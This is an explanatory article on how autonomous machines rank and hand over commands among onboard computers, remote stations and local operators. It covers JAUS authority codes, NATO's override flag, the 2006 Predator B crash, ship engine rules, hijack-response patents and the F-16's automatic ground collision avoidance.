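# Overriding an autonomous machine: command precedence, and what happens when the command channel is cut or sabotaged

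## What connects an operator to an autonomous machine?

An autonomous machine can run for long stretches under its own computer's control. Some drones, ships, warehouse vehicles, industrial robots and spacecraft work this way at least part of the time. People still give the machine its task, monitor it and must be able to stop it when it goes wrong. Commands can therefore come from the onboard computer, a person standing next to the machine or a control room many kilometres away. Precedence is the standing rule that ranks these sources when their commands conflict. Overriding the machine means using a source with higher precedence to take control from the current one.

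The command channel is the path from the place where a person gives an order to the motor, valve or brake that carries it out. A stop order has to pass through a button, several pieces of software, usually a radio link, some wiring and a valve before it slows a wheel. An override can fail at any point along this path.

### The yard truck

A yard truck shunts trailers between parking bays and loading docks at a warehouse or depot, and some are driverless. In The Robot Report's *Outrider designs safety system for autonomous yard trucks* (2025), the founder of Outrider, a Colorado company, describes its product as an 80,000-pound robot (about 36 tonnes) that works among lorries, delivery vans and warehouse staff. Outrider says that the truck has drive-by-wire steering, in which electrical signals replace a mechanical linkage, and that its safety mechanisms override unsafe behaviour and stop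 the truck when necessary. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, found in a preliminary assessment that the safety approach met its requirements, but this does not establish how a loaded truck behaves in a busy yard.

A simpler, hypothetical truck of the same kind takes commands from three sources. The first is the onboard controller, a computer that steers, accelerates and brakes during normal work, when no person is driving. The second is an operator in a remote control room, who has camera pictures, a steering wheel, pedals and a red stop button, and whose commands reach the truck by radio. The third is a panel on the truck's side, wired to the electronics inside, which a yard worker can use to stop the truck or creep it forward. The control room and the panel are both stations, meaning places from which a person sends the machine commands. All three sources act on the same steering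 motor and compressed-air brakes.

### From the button to the brake

Suppose the truck is reversing towards a dock and the operator in the control room notices a man behind the trailer. She presses the stop button.

The button closes a contact, and software at the station turns that into a message: which truck, which command, when. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*, point out that this software may alter the operator's input before it leaves the control centre, for instance by joining a few clicked points into a path. They write about public roads, but a yard needs the same parts. With a stop there is little to alter. The address matters more, because a room that looks after a dozen trucks can stop the wrong one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a machinery law that applies from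 20 January 2027, accordingly requires every remote control unit to identify clearly which machine it controls. (The law leaves out motor vehicles that come under the Union's road-vehicle rules, so it would govern a yard truck only if the truck falls outside those.)

A transmitter encodes the message and sends it over the link, which may run through an office network, a fibre cable, a mobile operator's equipment and finally the air between a mast and the truck's antenna. Each leg adds delay and can lose the message.

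The receiver on the truck decodes each message and should also check that it is intact and comes from an authorized station. A common way to do this is with a message authentication code, a short tag that the station computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver holds the same key, computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two tags differ. The European Union requires remote-controlled machinery to respond only to signals from the intended control units.

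The stop command now reaches the precedence logic, which can be a piece of software, a separate computer or a set of relays. At this moment the onboard controller is commanding reverse at walking pace, the side panel is idle, and the control room is commanding a stop. The precedence logic picks one of these and passes it on. If it runs on the same processor as the onboard controller, a crash that freezes one may freeze the other.

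The effect of the winning command depends on where it enters the driving software. Shi and colleagues divide that software into three stages: sense (build a picture of the surroundings), plan (choose a manoeuvre and a path) and act (work the steering, throttle and brakes). In their terms, a person is driving the vehicle if their input goes straight to the act stage, and assisting it if their input goes only to the sense or plan stage, where the vehicle's automation may still check the input, replan around it or override it. The operator's equipment does not determine whether they are driving or assisting. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a vehicle has stopped before a dark patch on the road. The operator steers around the patch or straight over it, and the software uses the wheel movement only as an indication of whether the patch is an obstacle.

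The stop button can likewise send its command to the planning software or directly to the brake controller. Going through the planning software lets the onboard controller brake smoothly and keep the trailer straight, but it works only while that software works. A direct command depends on much less of the system working, though the stop may be rougher.

At the end of the command path, a valve opens, air pressure changes and the brakes grip. This requires a working brake and electrical power for the valve and its electronics. An override uses the same brakes as the automated driving system. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that the automated driving system and the remote-control system share some of the vehicle's functional blocks. If a shared block fails, both systems lose control of the vehicle.

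Delay counts all along the way. If the truck moves at speed *v*, if *t* is the time between the press of the button and the moment the brakes grip, and if the brakes then slow the truck at a constant rate *a*, it travels

*v·t + v²/(2a)*

before it stands still. Take 15 kilometres an hour, or about 4.2 metres a second, and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. Half a second in the channel costs about 2.1 metres, braking costs another 2.9, and the truck stops after 5 metres. With a full second in the channel it needs 7. The figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the time the operator took to notice the man.

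The truck then encodes data from its wheel-speed sensors, brake-pressure sensors and cameras and sends it back to the station, which decodes it and displays the result on a screen. The operator has as much reason to doubt this return path as the outward one. A lamp that lights when the message leaves the room shows only that it was sent, and a receipt from the truck shows only that the receiver got it. Only a measured speed of zero, or a live picture of a stationary truck, shows that the truck has stopped.

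European Union law provides for a remote "supervisory function" for autonomous mobile machinery, which lets a supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see, directly or indirectly, the area where it moves and works, and while its protective devices are operational. Read literally, these conditions apply to stopping as well as starting, so a supervisor who could no longer see the area would also be unable to stop the machine remotely. The drafters may have been thinking only of starting and moving, but the wording makes no exception for stopping.

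### Override, handover and last-resort stop

In a handover, control of the truck passes between the onboard controller and the operator by agreement. When the controller encounters something it cannot resolve, such as a trailer parked across the lane, it sends the operator a request for help. The operator accepts, drives the truck around the obstacle and gives control back. Shi and colleagues call the road version "event-based remote driving". The remote driver takes over for a limited time or a particular section of the trip, then returns the task to the automation.

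An override does not need the onboard controller's agreement. When the operator sees the man behind the trailer, the controller has sent no request and its sensors detect no problem, but her command must still take precedence. This fits "remote intervention", a category Shi and colleagues report from earlier work, in which the operator overrides the automation by starting a safe stop or switching it off, without taking over the driving. An operator may also override the truck to halt it, then drive it clear by hand, and finish with an orderly handover back to the onboard controller.

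A last-resort stop is a separate means of halting the machine when ordinary commands fail. An override takes priority over other commands within the precedence logic, so it depends on that logic working. A last-resort stop has to work even when the logic has crashed, the receiver is dead or the onboard controller no longer responds, so it must reach the brakes or the drive power by another route. If the red button on the truck's side only sends a message to the onboard controller, it is another command source, perhaps a high-ranking one, rather than a last-resort stop, and it fails when the controller fails.

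The European Union's rules require most machinery to have an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode, but they exempt the travelling function from that requirement. A separate provision covers the last-resort stop for a moving truck or other self-propelled machine. Where safety requires it, an emergency device with a "fully independent" control must be able to slow and stop the machine if the main device fails or has no energy.

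### Four failures

Security engineers already have names for much of what can go wrong. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue called ATT&CK for ICS, which lists what attackers do to industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, waterworks and factories. Its terms describe deliberate attacks, but a flat battery or a forklift running over a cable can leave the truck in most of the same conditions. The table therefore lists each failure first, then the closest ATT&CK term.

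| Failure | At the yard truck | Closest terms in MITRE's catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| The command does not arrive | The operator presses stop, the receiver gets nothing, and the truck goes on reversing | Denial of control if the condition passes, loss of control if it lasts |
| A forged command arrives | The truck obeys an order to move that no authorised station sent | Manipulation of control |
| The command arrives but the truck does not carry it out | The precedence logic selects the stop, and the brake valve sticks | No exact term; loss of control where an attacker has damaged or locked the equipment |
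| The operator cannot see what the truck is doing | The picture freezes, or shows a stationary truck while the real one moves | Denial of view, loss of view, manipulation of view |

The first two terms differ in duration. MITRE's *Denial of Control* (2020) describes operators who temporarily cannot interact with the controls, while the process may continue, "but not necessarily in a desired state". Its example is the night in 2017 when warning sirens sounded across Dallas and staff at the emergency management headquarters could not turn them off. MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) covers a sustained loss, or a runaway condition, in which operators cannot issue any commands "even if the malicious ...". For the truck, the practical test is whether the stop button works again once the jamming ends or the cable is reconnected. If someone must first replace a controller, the incident is a loss of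 control.

Loss of control falls under two rows of the table because the term describes the operators' situation but not its cause. In attacks on American water utilities in 2026, intruders changed the passwords on controllers and locked the operators out. A working link would not have helped, because the controllers no longer accepted the operators' orders. In an attack on a German steel mill, reported by the country's information security office in 2014, control components themselves failed and a blast furnace shut down in an uncontrolled way, causing heavy damage.

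MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) covers more than forged commands, which are commands a machine accepts although no authorised station sent them. It also covers changes to set points and other parameters, such as a raised speed limit in the truck's settings. The tram network in Łódź, Poland, is a clear example of forgery. The network was working normally when it accepted signals from a student's remote control. Four trams derailed, and twelve people were hurt in the emergency stops that followed.

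MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) describes a sustained or permanent loss of the return path. Someone has to go to the equipment and restart it or operate it by hand, though the physical process may continue undisturbed in the meantime. Denial of view is the temporary form. Manipulation of view is worse than either, because the operator still receives information but it is false. An operator can also lose view and control together. Manufacturing Business Technology reported that after the attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025, the affected renewable plants kept producing power while the system operator could neither control nor monitor them as intended.

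An operator who has lost her live view of the machine also has trouble telling the failures apart. Suppose she presses stop and the screen stays frozen on a reversing truck. The command may have been lost on the way, it may have arrived but failed to stop the truck because a valve stuck, or the truck may have stopped as ordered and only the return link is dead. Each case calls for a different response, from trying another channel to sending someone into the yard, but she cannot tell from the control room alone which is right.

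### What a precedence rule cannot rank

A machine might rank commands from a remote room 3, those from a side panel 2 and those from its onboard controller 1. Its precedence logic obeys the highest-ranked command it receives at each moment, so the room overrides the other two when all three are sending commands. If the room's radio link is lost while the panel is idle and the onboard controller is calling for reverse, the logic correctly applies the rule by obeying the onboard controller. Raising the room's rank from 3 to 100 would change nothing, because the rule can rank only the commands that reach it.

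The rule also cannot correct a mistake made earlier in the channel. If the receiver accepts a forged command as coming from the room, the logic gives it the room's rank, and the forger gains whatever authority the owner has granted to the remote station. Nor can the rule correct a later failure, such as a valve that does not move when the logic sends it the right command.

The truck's control logic receives the same silence whether the control room has no orders to send or its orders are no longer getting through. Designers therefore add a timeout, a length of silence after which the machine treats the link as lost. Until the timeout expires, the onboard controller keeps control of the truck. With a timeout of two seconds, a truck travelling at 15 kilometres an hour covers a little over 8 metres before the silence has any effect.

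## How does a precedence switch decide whose command is obeyed?

As described so far, the yard truck's precedence switch obeys the highest-ranked command that reaches it. Two published standards for unmanned vehicles also require a station to ask for control first. While a station has control, the vehicle carries out its commands and ignores those from other stations. The standards differ in how a second station can take control from the first. One compares numbers, and the other uses a flag that a station either sets or leaves unset.

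### Authority codes

The numbers come from JAUS (Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems), a family of message standards from the engineering standards body SAE International. One of these standards, AS5710, defines a service called Access Control. A service here is a program on the vehicle, and its clients are the programs that send it requests. On the yard truck, the clients would be the remote desks, the side panel and the onboard controller.

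Every client has an authority code from 0 to 255, and OpenJAUS's *Message SetAuthority* gives 255 as the highest. The service also keeps two codes. The default code, *d*, is a fixed setting. The current code, *c*, is that of whichever client has control, and it returns to *d* when nobody does. OpenJAUS's *AccessControl*, a reference page generated from the SAE standard, lists what the service does with each request. The code in the request is written *r*.

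- If nobody has control, the service accepts any client with *r ≥ d*. It stores the client's address, sets *c* to *r* and starts a timer.
- If another client has control, the service accepts the newcomer only if *r > c*. It then sends the old holder a rejection message, sets *c* to *r* and restarts the timer. If *r ≤ c*, the newcomer gets the answer "insufficient authority" and the old holder stays.
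- If the request comes from the client already in control, the service restarts the timer, provided that *r ≥ d*. With a lower code the client loses control.

A client can also give up control with a release message. If the timer runs out before the holder repeats its request, the service releases control automatically. OpenJAUS's *Message ReportTimeout* (2019) defines the timeout as one byte, counted in whole seconds, so it can range from 1 to 255 seconds. A value of zero disables the timer, and the holder then keeps control however long it goes without repeating its request.

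Refusing equal codes matters because holders keep repeating their requests. If the service accepted *r = c*, two desks with the same code, each repeating its request every two seconds, would keep taking the truck from each other, and the truck would alternate between their steering commands. Under the actual rule, the first desk keeps control. The drawback is that if an operator faints, a colleague of equal rank cannot take over as long as the first operator's desk keeps repeating its request automatically. The repeated requests show that the desk's software and link are working, but not whether the operator is conscious.

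OpenJAUS describes the service as ignoring commands from all other clients "unless from a client with higher authority". This could mean that the truck obeys a stop command from a higher-ranked client that has not requested control. But in the steps above, a client can take control from another only by requesting it, so the cautious reading is that the request has to come first. A stop button on the side panel should therefore send both the request and the stop command at a single press.

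OpenJAUS's *Message RequestControl* (2019) lists a single field in the request, the authority code, which the client fills in. None of the steps above checks whether the client is entitled to the code it sends. If a technician set a desk to 255 by mistake, that desk could take control of the truck from everyone else. Something therefore has to check, before the request reaches Access Control, who is sending it and which code that sender may use.

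### The yard truck with codes

In this example, the onboard controller has code 50, each of two remote desks (A and B) has code 120, and the side panel has code 200. Whether people beside a machine should outrank a remote room is a separate question. The default code is 50 and the timeout is 5 seconds. Whichever source has control repeats its request every two seconds, and the table omits most of those repeats.

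| Time | Request | Does the service accept it? | In control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Onboard controller, 50 | Yes: nobody has control, and 50 is not below the default | Onboard controller |
| 20 s | Desk A, 120 | Yes: 120 is higher than 50, and the onboard controller gets a rejection | Desk A |
| 30 s | Desk B, 120 | No: 120 is not higher than 120 | Desk A |
| 31 s | Onboard controller, 50 | No: 50 is lower than 120 | Desk A |
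| 32 s | Desk A, 120 | Yes: it already has control, so the timer restarts | Desk A |
| 40 s | Side panel, 200 | Yes: 200 is higher than 120, and Desk A gets a rejection | Side panel |
| 45 s | Desk A, 120 | No: 120 is lower than 200 | Side panel |
| 60 s | Side panel releases control | No request to accept; the current code returns to 50 | Nobody |
| 61 s | Desk B, 120 | Yes: nobody has control, and 120 is not below the default | Desk B |

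Desk B got the truck at 61 seconds only because it asked before Desk A did. An operator who is refused can still find out who has the truck, since any client may query the service. In Active-IST, an open-source implementation of JAUS, the reply gives the identity and code of the client in control.

Suppose Desk B's last repeat reaches the truck at 100 seconds, and at 101 seconds a digger cuts the cable that serves only Desk B. Desk B keeps sending, but nothing arrives. At 103 seconds the operator at Desk A notices that something is wrong and requests control. The service refuses the request because a client with code 120 is still registered as having control of the truck. At 105 seconds the timer runs out. The service releases control, resets the current code to 50 and sends Desk B a notice that cannot get through. At 106 seconds Desk A requests control again with the same code, and the service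 accepts.

Desks A and B both had code 120 throughout, and the only thing that changed between Desk B's refusal and its acceptance was how long Desk A had been silent. The side panel could have taken over at 103 seconds without waiting, because its code, 200, was higher. If the digger had cut a cable that served both desks, only the panel and the onboard controller would have been left as clients.

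Four seconds passed between the cut and the release. If the truck keeps following Desk B's last driving command during that time, it covers nearly 17 metres at 15 kilometres an hour. A shorter timeout would reduce the distance but would also take control away during brief radio dropouts. With the timeout set to zero, the service would keep treating Desk B as the holder for as long as the cable stayed broken, so Desk A could not get the truck. Only a client with a code above 120 could take control.

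Provided that Access Control runs on a separate processor, the same timer also covers a frozen onboard controller, which stops repeating its request.

Restoring the link can give control to an unattended desk, because the first request for control and the later repeats are the same message. Suppose the onboard controller took the truck at 105 seconds, Desk A never asked for control, and engineers repair the cable at 300 seconds. If Desk B's software is still sending repeats, the service accepts the first one to arrive as a new request with code 120 and displaces the onboard controller. The truck then starts to follow a steering wheel that nobody may be holding. The desk's software should therefore stop repeating the request once confirmations stop coming back, and wait for a person to ask again.

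### NATO's override flag

NATO's agreement STANAG 4586 sets common messages for controlling unmanned aircraft, so that a ground station from one country can fly an aircraft from another. The openly available text is a draft of Edition 3 with no promulgation date. The precedence rule may differ in the finished Edition 3 (NATO, 2012) and in Edition 4 (NATO, 2017).

In the draft, a station requests control by sending an authorisation request that identifies the aircraft or payload (a camera, for instance) it wants to control. One field in the request has four settings: relinquish, request, override, and a broadcast request for finding out what is available. The station sends the request either directly to the aircraft or to a "vehicle specific module", software that translates between the common messages and one type of aircraft. The reply grants or denies control.

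A station in control of an aircraft keeps control until it disconnects, relinquishes control, or loses it to another station. Another station can take control only by "asserting override over the same functionality while the current CUCS is not" (CUCS is NATO's abbreviation for the core control system of a ground station). An override therefore displaces the station in control unless that station is also asserting override, and an ordinary request never does.

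Suppose two ground stations, North and South, both assert override, and North is already flying the aircraft. South's override fails because North is asserting override too. Repeating the override doesn't help, and South has to wait until North relinquishes control, drops its own override or disconnects. If a station's override counts as asserted for as long as it has control, the first station to take an aircraft by override cannot lose it to another override, even one from a more senior commander.

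NATO's description of the answering message is looser. It requires the module to deny control to a second station unless that station is commanding an override, but does not mention what the first station is doing. The two passages agree if this exception only permits the module to grant control and the stricter condition determines whether it does. A programmer working from the second passage alone could reasonably write code that gives South the aircraft when both stations assert override. Two products built from the same draft might then behave in opposite ways, so anyone pairing a station with an unfamiliar aircraft would have to test that case.

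JAUS has no such tie, because it ranks the stations by number. If North has 120 and South has 150, South gets the aircraft whenever it requests control. NATO's request has no field for rank, so people have to agree beforehand which station may use override and when. That may suit an alliance, whose members would otherwise have to agree on a common scale of numbers, but it means the vehicle can't distinguish a commander's override from a trainee's.

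The rule for keeping control also treats silence differently, because it depends on a broken connection rather than a timer. It doesn't specify how long a silence must last before the connection counts as broken. If North has asserted override and its computer then crashes, South's chance of taking control depends entirely on when the module registers North as disconnected. The draft also allows the module to sit on the ground, with the radio link between it and the aircraft. If that link fails, South can win control from the module and still be unable to reach the aircraft.

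For payloads, NATO uses a simpler ranking by function. One station can operate the camera while another flies the aircraft, but the camera station loses control as soon as the flying station specifically requests it, with no override needed.

The draft also uses "override" for something that happens within a single station's control. In the yard truck example, the onboard controller competes for control as a client with its own code. In NATO's scheme, the station in control instead chooses, separately for altitude, speed and course, whether the aircraft follows its stored plan or the operator's manual command. A third setting applies the manual value only until the aircraft reaches its next waypoint, then returns it to the plan. An operator could use that setting to climb above cloud and resume the planned altitude afterwards. If he forgot that he had chosen it, he could be surprised when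 the aircraft descended at the waypoint, because his manual command expires there even though his station is still in control.

### Matching the controls before a transfer

Both standards determine which station controls the vehicle, but neither standard's request includes the positions of the new station's levers, pedals or switches. Those positions are also commands. A throttle lever, for example, keeps commanding the same power until it is moved. When control passes from one station to another, the vehicle may therefore receive many new commands at once, even though nobody has moved a lever, pedal or switch.

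This caused a crash in Arizona on 25 April 2006. A Predator B, an unmanned aircraft with a 66-foot (20-metre) wingspan, was patrolling the southern border at night for United States Customs and Border Protection. It crashed about 10 nautical miles north-west of Nogales International Airport, within 100 yards of a house, and injured nobody. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how a change of consoles caused the aircraft to lose engine power.

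The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. Each console had a condition lever. On the console in control of the aircraft, the forward position opened the fuel valve, the middle closed it and shut down the engine, and the rear feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the wind. While the first console controlled the aircraft, the lever on the second adjusted the camera's iris. Forward opened the iris, the middle locked it, and the rear closed it. The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle.

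SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces parts of the NTSB's factual report, gives the pilot's account of what happened when the first console locked up during the flight. A screen went blank and came back with its data frozen, so he decided to move to the second console. The checklist required him to match the second console's controls to the first console's before switching, which meant pushing the condition lever forward. He said he was in a hurry and did not do it. When control passed to the second console, the lever position that had meant "hold the iris" became a command to cut off the fuel, and the engine stopped. Recorded data later confirmed the lever's position.

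No precedence rule would have prevented this. The pilot was allowed to switch consoles, the system gave control to the one he chose, and the aircraft obeyed that console's lever.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console did not normally show engine data on its main flight display, because camera operators did not need it. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant a lost satellite connection. The pilot then shut down the ground transmitter to make the aircraft start its lost-link procedure, which called for a climb. Without an engine, the aircraft could not climb and kept descending until the hills or the horizon blocked radio contact. The NTSB concluded that the second console was working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed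 the failure quickly.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the flight instructor required by his approval to fly. Both findings are fair. The pilot had logged only 27 hours on the Predator B, compared with 519 on the earlier Predator A, whose console had no condition lever. The procedures also called for a second qualified person at the consoles during a switch. The technician was there, but the pilot did not ask him to help.

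Even so, the design deserves more of the blame than the wording of the probable cause suggests. In July 2004, switching operating positions had also cut off the fuel to the engine of a closely related aircraft, though its Coast Guard crew managed to restart it. Pilots had to rely on a checklist to catch an error that the lever's usual position produced every time, and they had to do this after a console failure, when they were least likely to work patiently through a list. The control station's log recorded nine console lockups in three months, including two earlier that day. To deal with the latest, staff had swapped the main processor boards of the two consoles, which the NTSB pointed out may simply move the fault to the backup.

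The NTSB knew of a proposed change that would block a transfer while the lever positions did not match. It could not judge the result because Customs and Border Protection and the manufacturer, General Atomics, had not released the details it asked for. Such a block would have stopped the Nogales transfer until the pilot moved the lever, but it could also prevent a transfer that the pilot needs. If the first console is dead, there may be no trustworthy lever position to compare with. If a sensor on the second console is faulty, the pilot may be unable to leave a console that no longer works. Comparing the second console with the aircraft itself, for example with whether the fuel valve is open or closed, avoids the first problem. For the second, the pilot needs a way to deliberately override the block and a display of exactly which setting does not match.

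The switch could also transfer control at once but keep the vehicle's present settings until the operator moves each control to match them. At Nogales, the fuel valve would then have stayed open whatever the lever's position. But a new operator may push a lever and briefly get no response, which in an emergency could look like another lockup.

Agreed handovers leave more time for such checks. Ferreira (2023), in *Authority Handover Procedure and Safety Decision Strategy in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, built a handover procedure for drones that fly from one ground station's area into another's. A separate computer on the drone manages the change of authority, and Ferreira tested the procedure in simulation and then with a real flight controller. Because the handover is part of the planned route, the second station can prepare for it. The Nogales pilot had no such notice, and an operator who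 overrides a machine rarely gets any.

Unlike an aircraft, the yard truck can stand still while control is transferred. Suppose Desk A is reversing the truck with the wheel turned half left when Desk B takes over with its wheel straight and its selector in forward. The truck can brake to a halt and hold its brakes until Desk B's wheel and selector match the truck's steering angle and gear. Only driving commands should wait for that match. An operator who takes control because a man is behind the trailer needs the brakes immediately, whatever the position of her steering wheel.

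## Who should have the last word: the remote station, the people on the spot or the machine?

In the yard truck example, giving the highest code, 200, to the side panel was arbitrary. The designer could equally have given it to the control room or the onboard controller. Rules for ships' engines give priority to the people on the spot. Two patent filings for airliners give it to a ground station, and a system in the F-16 fighter lets the aircraft's computer overrule the pilot for a few seconds.

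### People on the spot first

Regulation 31 of chapter II-1 of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, covers the control of ships' engines. The U.S. Coast Guard lists it among automation rules that came into force internationally on 1 September 1984. The remote station here is the navigating bridge, on the same ship as the engine.

Regulation 31 lets officers on the bridge set the propeller's speed and direction of thrust, but only one location at a time can have remote control, and an indicator at each location must show which one has it. The crew can transfer control between the bridge and the machinery spaces only from the machinery space or the main machinery control room. An engineer can therefore take control of the engine without the bridge officers' agreement, and they can't take it back. The thrust must not change significantly during a transfer, which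 forbids a handover like the one that stopped the Predator B's engine at Nogales.

If the remote control fails, an alarm must sound and the engineers must still be able to run the engine locally. Until they take over, the propeller keeps its last set speed and direction, unless other essential design features make that impracticable. The bridge also has an emergency stop independent of its ordinary engine controls.

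An American rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires manual back-up control locations to be able to override all remote and automatic ones and to work independently of them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *46 CFR Part 62* defines independent equipment as equipment that works whatever the state or failure of other equipment, and local control as control from a place where the operator can directly handle and observe the machinery.

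Those definitions contain the best argument for putting local people first. An engineer beside the engine depends on fewer cables, computers and screens than an officer on the bridge, and can see whether the shaft is turning. If the remote system fails while the ship is drifting towards rocks, the engineer may be the only person who can still control the engine.

The drawback is that anyone who boards the ship and reaches the engine controls also has the highest rank. An intruder in the engine room could wreck the engine under any precedence rule, but a working panel also lets them drive the machine. On a crewed ship, locked doors and the engineers can keep intruders out. A truck parked in a yard at night may have neither, so its panel should do less. The yard truck's panel can only stop the truck or creep it forward, which limits what an intruder gains from having the highest rank.

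### The remote station first

Putting the remote station first makes most sense when the person at the controls may be acting under threat. In Boeing's proposal for dealing with airliner hijackings, *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel* (the published application behind US patent 7,142,971), Brown, Cameron and colleagues (2004) argue that a locked, bullet-proof cockpit door has a weakness, because the pilots can decide to open it if a hijacker threatens a passenger. If nobody on board can control the aircraft, a hijacker cannot take control by threatening the crew.

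The pilots could switch the system on with a button, and an airline office or government agency could do so by radio. A sensor on the cockpit door could also activate it if somebody forced the door or pounded on it hard enough. One switch on the aircraft then disconnects the cockpit controls from the flight computer, and another powers the autopilot from a supply that bypasses the circuit breakers the crew can reach. The aircraft flies a stored route or follows commands from the ground, and lands itself at a chosen site.

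The application gives several versions of who may switch the system off. In one, only a trained ground crew can do it, after landing. Another also requires officials to confirm that the threat is over. A third lets officials release the aircraft remotely in flight, but a hijacker could then threaten the passengers to pressure the officials, which is part of the problem the inventors set out to solve. Allowing release only on the ground avoids this, but then nobody can correct a false alarm in flight, and a captain locked out of the cockpit and hammering on the door could set off the sensor as easily as a hijacker.

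A patent is not evidence that anyone built the system, and FlightGlobal, reporting the grant, described it as a Boeing proposal. The system's main weakness would be its radio link. Brown and colleagues suggest a dedicated link, or priority over other messages on a shared one, but do not explain how the aircraft would check that a command came from a genuine station. An attacker who could impersonate the ground station would control the aircraft, and the pilots could not regain control. Breaking the link would do less harm, because the aircraft could still follow its stored route.

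*Method and Apparatus for Augmented Pilot Operations of Fly-by-Wire Vehicles*, a Canadian patent application filed in 2016, lists hacked ground systems and misuse of the aircraft by authorised ground staff among the risks of relying on ground control. Its design still lets the ground station cut power to the cockpit controls, and only the ground station can restore it.

For protection, the crew has a distress switch with a power supply that the ground station cannot cut. The switch sends a request to a navigation computer on the aircraft to find another ground station. The computer can reject the request because of nearby terrain or other aircraft, or because the crew has already made several requests. If the computer approves the request and another station accepts, the first station loses control, but the pilots do not get it back.

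This could help against one captured station. It would not help if the attacker had got into a network or obtained a key that all the stations shared. It also gives the last word to the computer on the aircraft, which now decides whether to remove a ground station that the pilots no longer trust.

### The machine first

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre, and the aircraft fell towards the ground. His instructor judged that he had less than four seconds to live. The aircraft rolled upright by itself, pulled into a climb at five times the force of gravity and levelled off. The pilot was unconscious and the instructor could only watch, so no person could have recovered the aircraft.

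The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken control. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains how it decides when to act. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and then pulled up at 5 g. Using a digital map, it divides the ground ahead into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each. If the predicted path touches the profile formed by these points, the computer starts the recovery. It does not intervene while a later recovery would still clear the ground.

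The system acts so late because pilots had learned to ignore earlier warnings or switch them off. Amy Burns, the programme manager, told Air Force Magazine that adding six warning systems to the F-16 had not changed its accident rate. In tests, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the engineers set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. A pilot who knows where the ground is will normally have pulled up before the system acts.

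*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of the 1998 flight tests, explains why the test team changed its mind about letting the pilot override the system at any time. The team had at first allowed this because pilots insisted on having final authority. But a wrong stick movement lasting 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of height. In one simulated blackout, the aircraft was descending at about 900 feet a second, so it would fall about 270 feet (82 metres) in 0.3 seconds, and further if the stick movement made the dive steeper.

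The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, within the aircraft's limits, and could switch the system off with a paddle on the control stick or by pushing with 19 pounds (about 85 newtons) of force. This let the pilot override the computer deliberately but not by moving the stick accidentally, and the system would stay on if the pilot was unconscious.

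The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. According to Air Force Magazine, pilots can still disable it or pull harder than its automatic 5 g, and the first pilot it saved pulled 7 g. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory developed the system, so this is not an independent count, but the rescues are stronger evidence for the system than either airliner patent offers for putting a remote station first.

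A computer with an inaccurate map or position estimate could still take over when the pilot was right. Griffin and colleagues give the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If an automatic recovery might violate either of the first two, the system must stay inactive. Monitoring software also checks the map, navigation and other parts that have no back-up before it allows a recovery. The pilot therefore stays in control when there is doubt, though the monitors may miss some faults.

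Automatic protections can also conflict with each other. Burns said that pulling up to avoid the ground could put an F-16 in another aircraft's path. Her team was working on a combined system to rank commands for avoiding the ground and commands for avoiding other aircraft.

Other designs let the machine refuse commands without taking over the whole manoeuvre. For a concept unmanned combat aircraft, the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehicle Control and Autopilot Requirements* gives manual control precedence over commands such as "hold" or "land", which in turn take precedence over the stored mission. Protective modes rank above all three. An operator could set an altitude below which the aircraft would not descend, even on command, to guard against orders given "in the heat of the moment". Flight software would also ignore commands that would stall the aircraft. A later Boeing patent,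 *Automated safe flight vehicle* (Jones, Wenberg and Whelan, 2013), has the aircraft follow an operator's request to leave its planned path only within limits.

Such limits suit dangers that the machine can measure better than a tired or distracted person, but they work less well when the danger depends on something its sensors can't detect. An altitude floor that prevents a careless descent could also prevent a necessary emergency landing, unless the operator can remove it in time.

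### When two pilots have equal rank

Two airline pilots present a different problem, because both are trained, both are authorised and either may be right. On an Airbus A320, each has a sidestick. FlyByWire Simulations, a flight-simulator project, documents how the controls combine their commands. If *a* and *b* are the two stick positions, each between −1 (fully forward) and +1 (fully back), the combined command is

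*max(−1, min(1, a + b))*.

The computer adds the two pilots' stick positions and limits the sum to what one stick could command alone. If one pilot pushes fully forward and the other pulls fully back, the sum is zero.

Adding the two pilots' inputs does not settle who is in control, so each stick has a takeover button. Holding it down disables the other stick. Once the button has been held for 40 seconds, the other stick stays disabled until either pilot presses a takeover button. If both pilots press their buttons, the last one to press gets control. FlyByWire Simulations' *Warning Panel* describes a red arrow in front of the pilot whose stick is disabled and a voice message that announces which side has priority.

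When two controllers have equal authority, JAUS and NATO's draft override rule both leave control with the station that already has it. The Airbus button instead gives control to the person trying to take over, which suits two people who sit side by side and can talk, but not two operators who are far apart.

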